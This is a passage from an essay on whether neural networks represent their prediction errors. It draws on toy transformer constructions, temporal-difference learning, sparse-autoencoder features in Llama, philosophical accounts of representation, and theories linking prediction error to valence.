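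With eight examples, the fine-tuned model reached 42% accuracy on AGNews and 49% on SST-2. It needed 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples. They suggest that the prompt helps the model recognise a task it has already learned. The model could do this without computing prediction errors on the examples, although it might still compute them.

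### An error whose target is partly a prediction

More direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The value of a state is the total reward that the system can expect from there on, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. When the system moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives the reward $r$, the temporal-difference error is

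$$\delta = r + \gamma\, v(s') - v(s),$$

where $v$ is the current estimate of the value. The target is $r + \gamma\,v(s')$, so it contains a prediction itself. If the estimates are 5 for the old state and 8 for the new one, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and no reward, the error is $7.2 - 5 = 2.2$. The estimate for the old state should rise, although the system has received nothing yet.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built a linear-attention network that learns values this way from its prompt. A feature vector $\phi$ describes each state, and the estimated value is $w \cdot \phi$. The token for transition $j$ contains the old state's features $\phi_j$, the next state's discounted features $\gamma\phi'_j$, and the reward $r_j$ in the label entry. The query token contains the features of the state whose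 value the network should predict, and zeros elsewhere.

In the simplest version, each layer makes the update

$$\ell_j \leftarrow \ell_j + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i\;\phi_i \cdot (\gamma\phi'_j - \phi_j).$$

If we let $w$ change by $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i \ell_i\,\phi_i$ in each layer, starting from zero, the label entry after $k$ layers is

$$\ell_j^{(k)} = r_j + \gamma\,w_k\cdot\phi'_j - w_k\cdot\phi_j ,$$

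which is exactly the temporal-difference error. Wang and colleagues state their theorem only for the query's prediction, but two steps of their proof together give this formula.

The table follows a short example. The first state has feature 2 and leads to a second state with feature 1, with a reward of 1. The second state leads to a final state with feature 0, with a reward of 4. We set $\gamma = 0.5$, $\eta/N = 0.1$ and the query's feature to 3.

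| | $w$ | Entry of transition 1 | Entry of transition 2 | Entry of the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.4 | −1.8 |
| After layer 2 | 0.96 | −0.44 | 3.04 | −2.88 |

After the first layer, for instance, the error for transition 1 is $1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.6 \cdot 1 - 0.6 \cdot 2 = 0.1$.

### What training adds

In the regression networks, the label entry holds the error almost automatically, but here only the subtraction of $w \cdot \phi_j$ is automatic. The next-state term requires its own block in the query-key matrix, and the query token never uses that block because it has no next state.

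Without the block, the label entries after the first layer would be −0.2 and 3.4 instead of 0.1 and 3.4. A one-layer network would still predict 1.8, but a second layer would take the wrong entries as input and predict 2.7 instead of 2.88.

Wang and colleagues found that their one-layer networks lacked the next-state block after training, while those with two, three or four layers always included it. The block can affect the prediction only by changing what later layers read from the transition tokens, so its presence is good evidence that training shaped these entries for later layers to use. The regression experiments could not show this.

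The clearest match came from a three-layer network that used the same matrices in every layer. The researchers left every matrix entry free and trained on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. The trained matrices, averaged over 30 random seeds, closely matched the construction after a correction for scale. The method did not appear when the features or the transition probabilities were the same in every task.

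These are still small networks trained to estimate values, and their inputs already put the rewards and features in separate coordinates. A model trained on text would have to identify the rewards and features from the words.

### Temporal-difference features in Llama

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for such errors in Llama 3 70B, an 80-layer model trained to predict text. For each layer and task, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then correlated these features with the errors of a Q-learning program. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state, and its temporal-difference error uses the value of the best next action.

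The three tasks were as follows:

- In the two-step task, Llama chose left or right twice per episode and received points only after the second choice. It played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven.
- In the grid task, Llama predicted the moves of 50 Q-learning programs that were learning to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 grid.
- In the graph task, Llama read 401 words from a random walk through 15 connected words and predicted each next word. There are no rewards here, so the error concerns how often each word will come up later.

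In the two-step task, Q-learning described Llama's choices better than a version that ignored future rewards. The smaller Llama 8B performed at about chance level, so the researchers did not analyse it further.

| Task | Correlation with the temporal-difference error | Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | 0.58 for the best feature, in layer 34 | Set this feature to zero | Llama earned fewer points, and its choices were less like Q-learning |
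| Grid | At least 0.75 for each of four features, from layer 40 onwards | Set all four to zero | Llama predicted the moves less accurately |
| Graph | 0.60 for the best feature | Set the best feature, in layer 64, to zero | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%, where 25% is the maximum |

As a control in the first two tasks, Demircan and colleagues removed the features least correlated with the temporal-difference error from the same layers. This had little effect on the grid predictions and did not make the two-step choices less like Q-learning. In the graph task, the features correlated much more with the temporal-difference error (0.60) than with a simpler signal, the surprise at each next word (0.18). A different similarity measure gave the same ranking for the same model.

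This goes further than a probe, since the features affect behaviour. But they are far from an exact match to an explicit error. A correlation of 0.58 leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and one of 0.75 leaves almost half. The features also cannot be negative, so following a signed error would take either a single feature with a constant added or two features, much like the two attention heads in Bai and colleagues' construction.

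The comparison signal was also an average. Demircan and colleagues averaged the error over the last four transitions in the two-step task and over the whole history in the other two tasks. An average is not enough to correct the individual values. If one state has an error of 2 and another has −2, the average is zero, although both estimates need to change. Wang and colleagues' network keeps a separate error for each transition, and the next layer multiplies it by that transition's features.

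The features found in the two-step task may not be the quantity that updates the values, because the researchers recorded activations at the word just before each choice, not where the points appear in the text. A network could compute each error where the points appear and carry only a summary forward to the next choice. The features might then reflect recent surprise, which would be useful for deciding whether to try something else.

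The interventions don't distinguish between these possibilities. When Demircan and colleagues fixed the two-step feature at −10, later features correlated less with both the action values and the temporal-difference errors. Damage to any feature that the values depend on could have this effect. If the feature is the error itself, a negative setting should lower the estimated value of the action Llama has just taken, and a positive setting should raise it, by amounts that grow with the size of the setting. Demircan and colleagues call for tests on other language models and leave open which parts of Llama compute the signal.

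## What it takes to represent an error

Researchers can agree on what a network computes and still disagree about what it represents. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) ran a patching test like the one described earlier on small transformers doing a division problem. At the token that gives the position of the requested digit, a linear probe recovered the quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. They replaced what the answer positions received from that token with what they received in another prompt. When the two prompts had different quotients but the same digit position, the answer never changed. When only the digit position differed, the network gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time.

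Darade and Thorat conclude that the network represents the quotient but that this route to the answer doesn't carry it. Someone who reserves "representation" for information that a system uses would say that the network doesn't represent the quotient at this token, unless some other computation uses it there. Both descriptions fit the experiment, and whether a regression network represents its prediction errors also depends on which definition we use.

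### Four standards

The least demanding standard is that an activation carries information about the error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) places this idea in a long tradition, in which smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature, and uses it to explain why probes make sense. On its own, the standard is too easy to meet here, because the prompt and the network's weights together determine every prediction error at every layer. The prompt therefore carries complete information about the errors before the first layer has run, and a sufficiently powerful probe could calculate them from it.

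Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, limits how much work it can take to extract explicit information. He writes that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed" (quoted in Steiner 2005, *Mental Explicitness*). One of his conditions is that the system can read a symbol in constant time, so harder cases don't take longer. This makes explicitness a matter of degree. If the label is 4 and the prediction is 1.8, an entry that contains 2.2 records the error more explicitly than two entries that contain 4 and 1.8, and these record it more explicitly than the raw prompt.

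Steiner objects that this confuses information a system could access with information it is accessing. By his definition, explicit content requires a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content at that moment. The structure can be spread over many units and share some of them with other structures. But if exactly the same units carry two contents at the same time, neither content is explicit.

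A third standard is based on what the activation does in the system. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argues that a state doesn't become a representation just by responding reliably to one thing and causing another. A gun's firing pin responds to the trigger and causes the shot, but nobody needs to say that it represents the trigger. For Ramsey, a state counts as a representation if we have to treat it as standing for something to explain how the system works. One role he accepts is serving as an input to a step in a larger calculation. For example, a multiplication subroutine only multiplies if its inputs stand for numbers.

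In Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a component represents a property if its correlation with the property helps explain how the system performs a task, and if learning or selection has stabilised that performance. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) uses a related account, in which a representation passes between a sender and a receiver that have evolved, learned or been built to cooperate.

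Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas of this kind into tests for language networks, based on three criteria:

- **Information.** The activations bear information about the property. The test is whether a probe can recover it.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task. The test is an intervention that makes the property harder to decode and leaves the activation otherwise unchanged. The output should get worse.
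- **Misrepresentation.** The activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong. Harding tests this with a second intervention, which corrects the activation.

Harding describes these as building blocks for a theory rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. The properties she considers are categories from a finite list, such as noun or verb. Because prediction errors are numerical, a probe for them has to output a number instead of a category.

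### The five cases

The two-pair example has inputs 1 and 2, labels 1 and 4, and a query input of 3. After the first layer of the label-entry network, the errors are 0.1 and 2.2 and the prediction is 2.7. The second layer raises the prediction to 4.05, closer to the least-squares answer of 5.4.

**The label entry that a next layer reads** passes easily. If we set both entries to zero after the first layer, the prediction stays at 2.7 instead of moving closer to 5.4. Harding worries that researchers running such a test don't know how the rest of the system decodes the information, so she substitutes a range of plausible probes. Here we know how the entry is decoded, because the next layer's value matrix picks it out and reverses its sign. The entry also does a job of the kind Ramsey accepts, since the layer's calculation is a gradient step only if its inputs are errors.

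The step has to be useful, though. In the network with the reversed step size, the fit gets worse with every layer. Its label entries are exact errors too, and the second layer reads them, which takes the prediction from −2.7 to −6.75. Setting the entries to zero would improve the output. The errors have an effect, but the network doesn't use them to perform the task, so they fail the criterion of use. They also fail Shea's requirement of a history, since no training for accuracy would have stabilised such a step.

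Some philosophers also require that explicit information be usable in a variety of ways. According to Steiner, Andy Clark measures explicitness both by how easily a system can use information and by how many ways it can use it. The label entry would rate poorly for variety, because only one matrix uses it, and for only one purpose. Steiner convincingly replies that this criterion would exclude the contents of any specialised process that doesn't share its results widely, such as an early stage of vision, even if those contents are physically present and affect behaviour.

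After the last layer, the label entry contains the exact errors, −0.35 and 1.3, but changing them would not affect the prediction. The errors would be immediately available to a later layer, but there isn't one, so Kirsh's standard is hard to apply. If a designer added a third layer, the same two numbers would have a use, so whether they are representations depends on the rest of the network.

**The error appears in a score** in Bai and colleagues' construction, as a signed dot product before the ReLU and as a pair of scores in two heads after it. The error disappears when the layer has finished, but none of the four standards requires a representation to last. It can also be split between heads, at least for Steiner, since a structure can be distributed. Because of this split, a test of whether the error is used has to change both heads. Removing only the overshoot head in the second layer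 would have no effect, because both its scores are zero there.

**The zero-start label** is harder to classify because the error and the label are the same number. A probe recovers the error, the layer reads it directly, and erasing it spoils the prediction, but all of this is equally true of the label. Steiner's rule about shared units applies exactly, since one number in one place would have to represent both the error and the label. It is simpler to say that the number represents the label, because calling it an error explains nothing more about what the layer does.

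**The folded error** shows how a careless test of use can go wrong. In the error-free network, erasing the label from an example token removes information about that example's error and makes the output worse. That doesn't show that the network uses the error, because the erasure also removes the label, which the network needs, and so doesn't leave the activation "otherwise unchanged". In the version whose example tokens accumulate predictions, we can change the error alone. After the first layer, the token of example 1 holds the label 1 and the prediction 0.9. Raising the prediction to 1.9 changes the error a probe would calculate from 0.1 to −0.9, but the output remains 4.05.

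Kirsh's standard is less clear-cut for this network. A value matrix could compute the error with one subtraction as it reads the token, so by speed of access the error is as explicit as in the label-entry network. In the other version, where the example tokens never change, a later layer would first have to calculate the prediction, so the error is much less accessible.

The last column of the table follows the standards that require the network to use the error, because people normally say that a network represents an error in order to explain its predictions.

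| Case | Can a probe recover the error? | Is it readily available? | Does the network use it as an error? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label entry read by a next layer | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the step helps the task | Represents the error |
| Label entry after the last layer | Yes | Yes, but nothing reads it | No | Carries information about the error |
| Error in a score | Yes, inside the layer | Yes | Yes; after the ReLU, only as a pair of scores | Represents the error while the layer runs |
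| Zero-start label | Yes, because it is the label | Yes | No test separates this from using the label | Represents the label |
| Folded error | Depends on what the example tokens hold | One subtraction away, or further | No | Does not represent the error |

Whether we can say that a trained network represents an error depends on the evidence that the network uses it. Harding notes that it is unclear whether in-context learning itself can stabilise a task in Shea's sense. This doubt matters for language models, which learn from text in general, but less for the regression networks, because their training task is the same one they perform in context.

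### Whether the label entry can be wrong

The first case still has to meet Harding's third criterion, which requires that a representation can be wrong, as maps and beliefs can. In the label-entry network, the entry equals the label minus the prediction by algebra. If the entry can never be wrong, it may be a bad candidate for a representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out a similar consequence of Fred Dretske's account of information, on which a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true.

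One response is to drop the misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes it because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything alone, so a test for representation can leave misrepresentation out.

The label entry isn't guaranteed to match the error, because the algebra holds only under certain conditions. Similarly, a thermometer follows the temperature by physical law only if its glass is intact and its scale is correct. In a network whose scores depend slightly on the labels, the first entry in the earlier calculation was 0.082 instead of 0.1. A number beyond the clipping limit, or a query token that the layers process as an example, can also cause a mismatch.

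The next layer multiplies the number it receives by the input and changes the prediction accordingly. This is a gradient step only if the number is the error, so the receiver's function sets the standard by which 0.1 is right and 0.082 is wrong. Without that standard, a sceptic could say that 0.082 accurately records whatever quantity equals 0.082. Pain and Mann's account of representation also makes content depend on what the sender and receiver are for.

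The causal network, in which each example can attend only to itself and earlier ones, has a larger mismatch. After three layers, the model that answers the query has $w = 1.739$, so its error on the first example is $1 - 1.739 = -0.739$. The label entry of that example contains 0.729, which is nearly the same size but has the wrong sign. With the entry unchanged, the fourth layer moves the prediction from 5.22 to 5.75, past the least-squares answer of 5.4. If we replace the entry with −0.739, the prediction becomes 5.31. Correcting the entry improves the output, which is the effect Harding's intervention is designed to detect.

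But 0.729 is also the exact error of the model at the first example's own position. Whether the entry misrepresents one quantity or correctly represents another depends on what it is for. The examples' entries affect the output only through the query's prediction, which favours calling this one a misrepresentation. But the next layer also uses the entry to update the model at the first position, and 0.729 is the right number for that update. The criterion can therefore be met only after deciding what the entry represents, which the activations don't settle.

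### Whether the error is about the network's own prediction

Shea (2012) argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* that the brain's reward prediction errors are representations of representations. When a reward is larger than expected, the signal is about the stored expectation, which was too low and should rise. If this applies to the label entry, the 2.2 on example 2 means that the network's prediction for that example was 2.2 too low.

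The entry can be read more plainly as the part of the label that the network hasn't accounted for yet, which is a fact about the label. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the layers as changing the regression targets, and the second layer does process 2.2 exactly as it would process a new label of 2.2. The entry is therefore ambiguous at every depth, just as the zero-start label was, because the same number is both the error of the current model and the target for a new model that starts from zero.

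The evidence for calling the entries errors comes from the query token. There, each layer adds its output to the predictions of the earlier layers, which is correct only if the entries contain the part of the labels that those predictions missed. This supports calling the entry a discrepancy between label and prediction, which is the content that Pain and Mann attribute to prediction errors in the brain. It doesn't show that the entry is about a prediction stored elsewhere in the network. The label-entry network stores no prediction for example 2 and no linear model, only the difference.

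Bai and colleagues' network does store the model, so later layers can reduce the effect of a disturbance to it. Suppose we raise $w$ from 0.9 to 1.2 in every token after the first layer, so that the prediction for the query would be 3.6 instead of 2.7. The next layer calculates new errors from the changed model, −0.2 and 1.6, and moves $w$ to 1.5, compared with 1.35 without the disturbance. The disturbance now raises the prediction by 0.45 instead of 0.9, and this difference halves again with each further layer.

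The label-entry network stores a prediction only at the query token. If we raise that prediction from 2.7 to 3.6, the examples' entries stay at 0.1 and 2.2, and the second layer adds 1.35 as before. The prediction stays 0.9 too high no matter how many layers follow.

The error in Bai and colleagues' network therefore depends on the state of the stored model and is used to change that model. This is close to what Shea describes. The error in the label-entry network has no such link to the prediction the network will output. It represents an error, but there is little reason to call it a representation of a representation.

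### Correcting errors without representing them

Each layer of the error-free network brings the predictions closer to the labels in the example, so it would be natural to say that the network corrects its errors, even if it doesn't represent them. Daniel Dennett's well-known example of such a description is a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early", although no part of the program explicitly encodes this goal. The description can be useful, even for predicting moves, without identifying any part of the program.

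However, "corrects its errors" can mean two things. A network may only reduce its errors from layer to layer, or it may also undo errors that come from outside, as a thermostat does when somebody opens a window. The disturbance test distinguishes the two. The error-free network reduces its errors in an ordinary run, but when 0.9 is added to the query's output entry after the first layer, it cannot undo the change and its prediction stays 0.9 too high.

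Delta-rule layers are the opposite case. If the stored $W$ is 0.1 and the layer processes the pair $(2, 4)$ with a write strength of 0.1, the update changes $W$ to 0.86. If we first raise $W$ to 0.2, the update changes it to 0.92, so a difference of 0.1 before the update becomes 0.06 after it. This happens in every program that implements the layer, including one that blends old and new values and never computes an error.

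| Network | Is the error an activation that something reads? | Share of a disturbance that remains after the next update |
|---|---|---|
| Label-entry network | Yes | 100% |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes | 50% |
| Delta-rule layer, program that blends values | No | 60% |
| Error-free network | No | 100% |

The percentages are specific to these numerical examples and would change with the step size. The table contains all four combinations of representing the error and recovering from a disturbed prediction, so neither property implies the other. A network can represent its errors exactly and still be unable to recover, and a delta-rule layer can recover even though none of its activations equals the error. The weaker claim about the folded error is therefore true if it means that the error is reduced, but needs a separate test if it means that the network recovers from a disturbed prediction.

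A functionalist, who holds that a state is defined by what it does, might think it misguided to look for where the error is located. On this view, if two networks turn the same prompts into the same predictions, it should make no difference whether the error is in a label entry, in two scores, or spread through the calculation. Mallory gives this position some support in *Formats of representation in large language models*, where he argues against looking for one kind of vehicle or one format in neural networks, since a single network may contain several.

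This is right about place and format. Under the verdicts above, an error that exists briefly in a pair of scores counts, and one along a diagonal direction in the residual stream would count too. But functionalism is about the roles of internal states as well as the system's outputs. The label-entry network and the error-free network give different outputs when a researcher changes the same label entry between their layers, so something inside them plays a different role. A functionalist therefore has as much reason as anyone to treat the two networks differently.

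The reply is much stronger for two programs that run the same delta-rule layer, because changing the layer's inputs doesn't reveal a difference between them. Even if only one has the error as a separate activation, it seems better to say that both carry out the same error-correcting update than that only one represents an error. Someone who, like Steiner, requires a distinct physical structure would disagree, and would have to accept that changing the software can remove a representation.

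### Error neurons and errors in dendrites

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about the brain. In predictive processing, as Pain and Mann describe it, higher levels of the brain send down predictions of what lower levels will do. The lower levels send up the prediction error, and the higher levels adjust their models to reduce it. In the classical version of this theory, separate neurons signal the errors.

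In *Where is the error?*, Mikulasch, Rudelt and colleagues (2023) consider the experimental evidence for such neurons inconclusive. They propose that neurons compute errors in their dendrites, the branches through which they receive input. Signals from outside excite a dendrite, while inhibition driven by neighbouring neurons cancels the part of the input that the network already predicts. The remaining local voltage reflects the error and affects when the neuron fires and how its connections change. The neuron's output, however, carries its estimate of what caused the input, not the error.

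A separate error neuron resembles a scratch entry, which holds the error and makes it available to the rest of the system. The dendritic error is more like the dot product before the ReLU in Bai and colleagues' network. It has a definite location and an effect there, but it never leaves the unit that computes it. Recording only the spikes sent between neurons would miss it, just as inspecting only the residual stream between layers would miss an error in a score or a value vector.

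Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so to represent an error's sign they need either a baseline rate that can go up or down or two populations, one for each direction. Using two populations corresponds to the solution with two heads. A dendrite's voltage can rise or fall, so it can represent a signed error in one place, as the dot product does.

Under both proposals, the brain represents errors by the standards that require a representation to be used. The proposals differ on where the errors are and how far they travel. Failing to find error neurons would count against the classical proposal, but it would not show that the brain represents no errors. That would take evidence that the brain works something like the error-free network, in which neither a firing rate nor a voltage tracks the difference between input and prediction.

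The dendritic proposal complicates Pain and Mann's account, which treats prediction errors as signals sent from a model at one level to a model at another. If the error never leaves the cell, the sender and the receiver must both be parts of one neuron, perhaps the synapses that produce the voltage and the mechanisms that respond to it. The definition doesn't seem to rule this out, but the signals that travel between levels would then not be prediction errors.

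### Prediction error and valence

Some theories explain valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state, in terms of prediction errors or how fast those errors change. If one of these theories is true, a network with explicit errors may have part of what is needed for pleasant and unpleasant states, depending on what the theory requires.

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, identify valence with the rate at which free energy falls, so valence is positive when free energy is falling and negative when it is rising. Free energy measures how badly a system's model fits its input, and in the simplest cases it grows with the squared prediction error. This definition depends only on how free energy changes over time, and free energy can fall whether or not any part of the system represents an error.

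If we apply the definition literally to the toy networks, using the sum of squared errors on the examples in place of free energy, it gives the same result for a represented error as for a folded one. The sum falls from 17 to 4.85 to 1.81 over two layers in both the label-entry network and the error-free network. With the reversed step size, it rises from 17 to 37.25 to 82.81. Few people would say that the first two networks have pleasant experiences and the third has unpleasant ones. This doesn't refute Joffily and Coricelli, who have living agents in mind, but it means that the rate of change can't be sufficient without some further condition on the system.

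Their paper also gives valence the function of adjusting how quickly the agent learns when the world changes. That function requires something in the agent to respond to the rate of change, but the bare definition doesn't. Nothing in the label-entry network responds this way. The network holds the individual errors, but no activation holds the sum of their squares. Each layer also overwrites the old errors, so a later layer couldn't compare the old sum with the new one.

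Carver and Scheier (1990), in *Origins and Functions of Positive and Negative Affect*, describe people as systems that reduce the distance between their situation and their goals. A second process monitors how fast the distance shrinks and compares this speed with a standard. Progress faster than the standard feels good, and slower progress feels bad. Such a system must represent the speed in one signal and its difference from the standard in another. An explicit prediction error is neither of these signals.

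A third group of theories uses the errors themselves. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A Computational and Neural Model of Momentary Subjective Well-Being*, asked people how happy they were while they made a series of gambles. The answers depended on recent expectations and recent reward prediction errors, with the latest having the most weight. In this model, the signed error for each outcome has to leave some trace that lasts until the person answers. A running total that each outcome adjusts would be enough, so the model doesn't require a separate neuron or population of neurons for the error.

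Unlike the regression errors, the errors in this last group are about reward. A positive reward error means things went better than expected. A label that exceeds the prediction by 2.2 is neither good nor bad for the network. Flipping the sign of every label in the prompt would change the error to −2.2 without making anything worse, and the training loss treats the two errors alike. A larger error is worse only by the standard of the training procedure, which doesn't operate while the network is answering a prompt.

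The temporal-difference errors in Wang and colleagues' network, and the related features in Llama, have the right kind of sign but lack most of what people associate with valence. A pleasant or unpleasant state usually affects what an animal seeks or avoids, what it attends to, and how it acts in situations mostly unrelated to the state's original cause. Wang and colleagues' network only outputs an estimated value. The Llama features affected choices in a game with points, which is closer, but the experiments didn't test for effects outside the task.

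If an explicit, signed error that changes a stored model were enough for valence, there would also be implausibly many pleasant and unpleasant events. The delta-rule layers of Kimi-K3 would produce thousands of them for every word of text, even text of no importance to the model, and an equivalent program could remove them all. A defender of an error theory can avoid this by adding conditions, for example that the errors concern the system's own goals, that they combine into a signal for the whole system, or that the system is conscious. The theory would then depend mostly on these conditions, and a researcher would have to look for each one separately.
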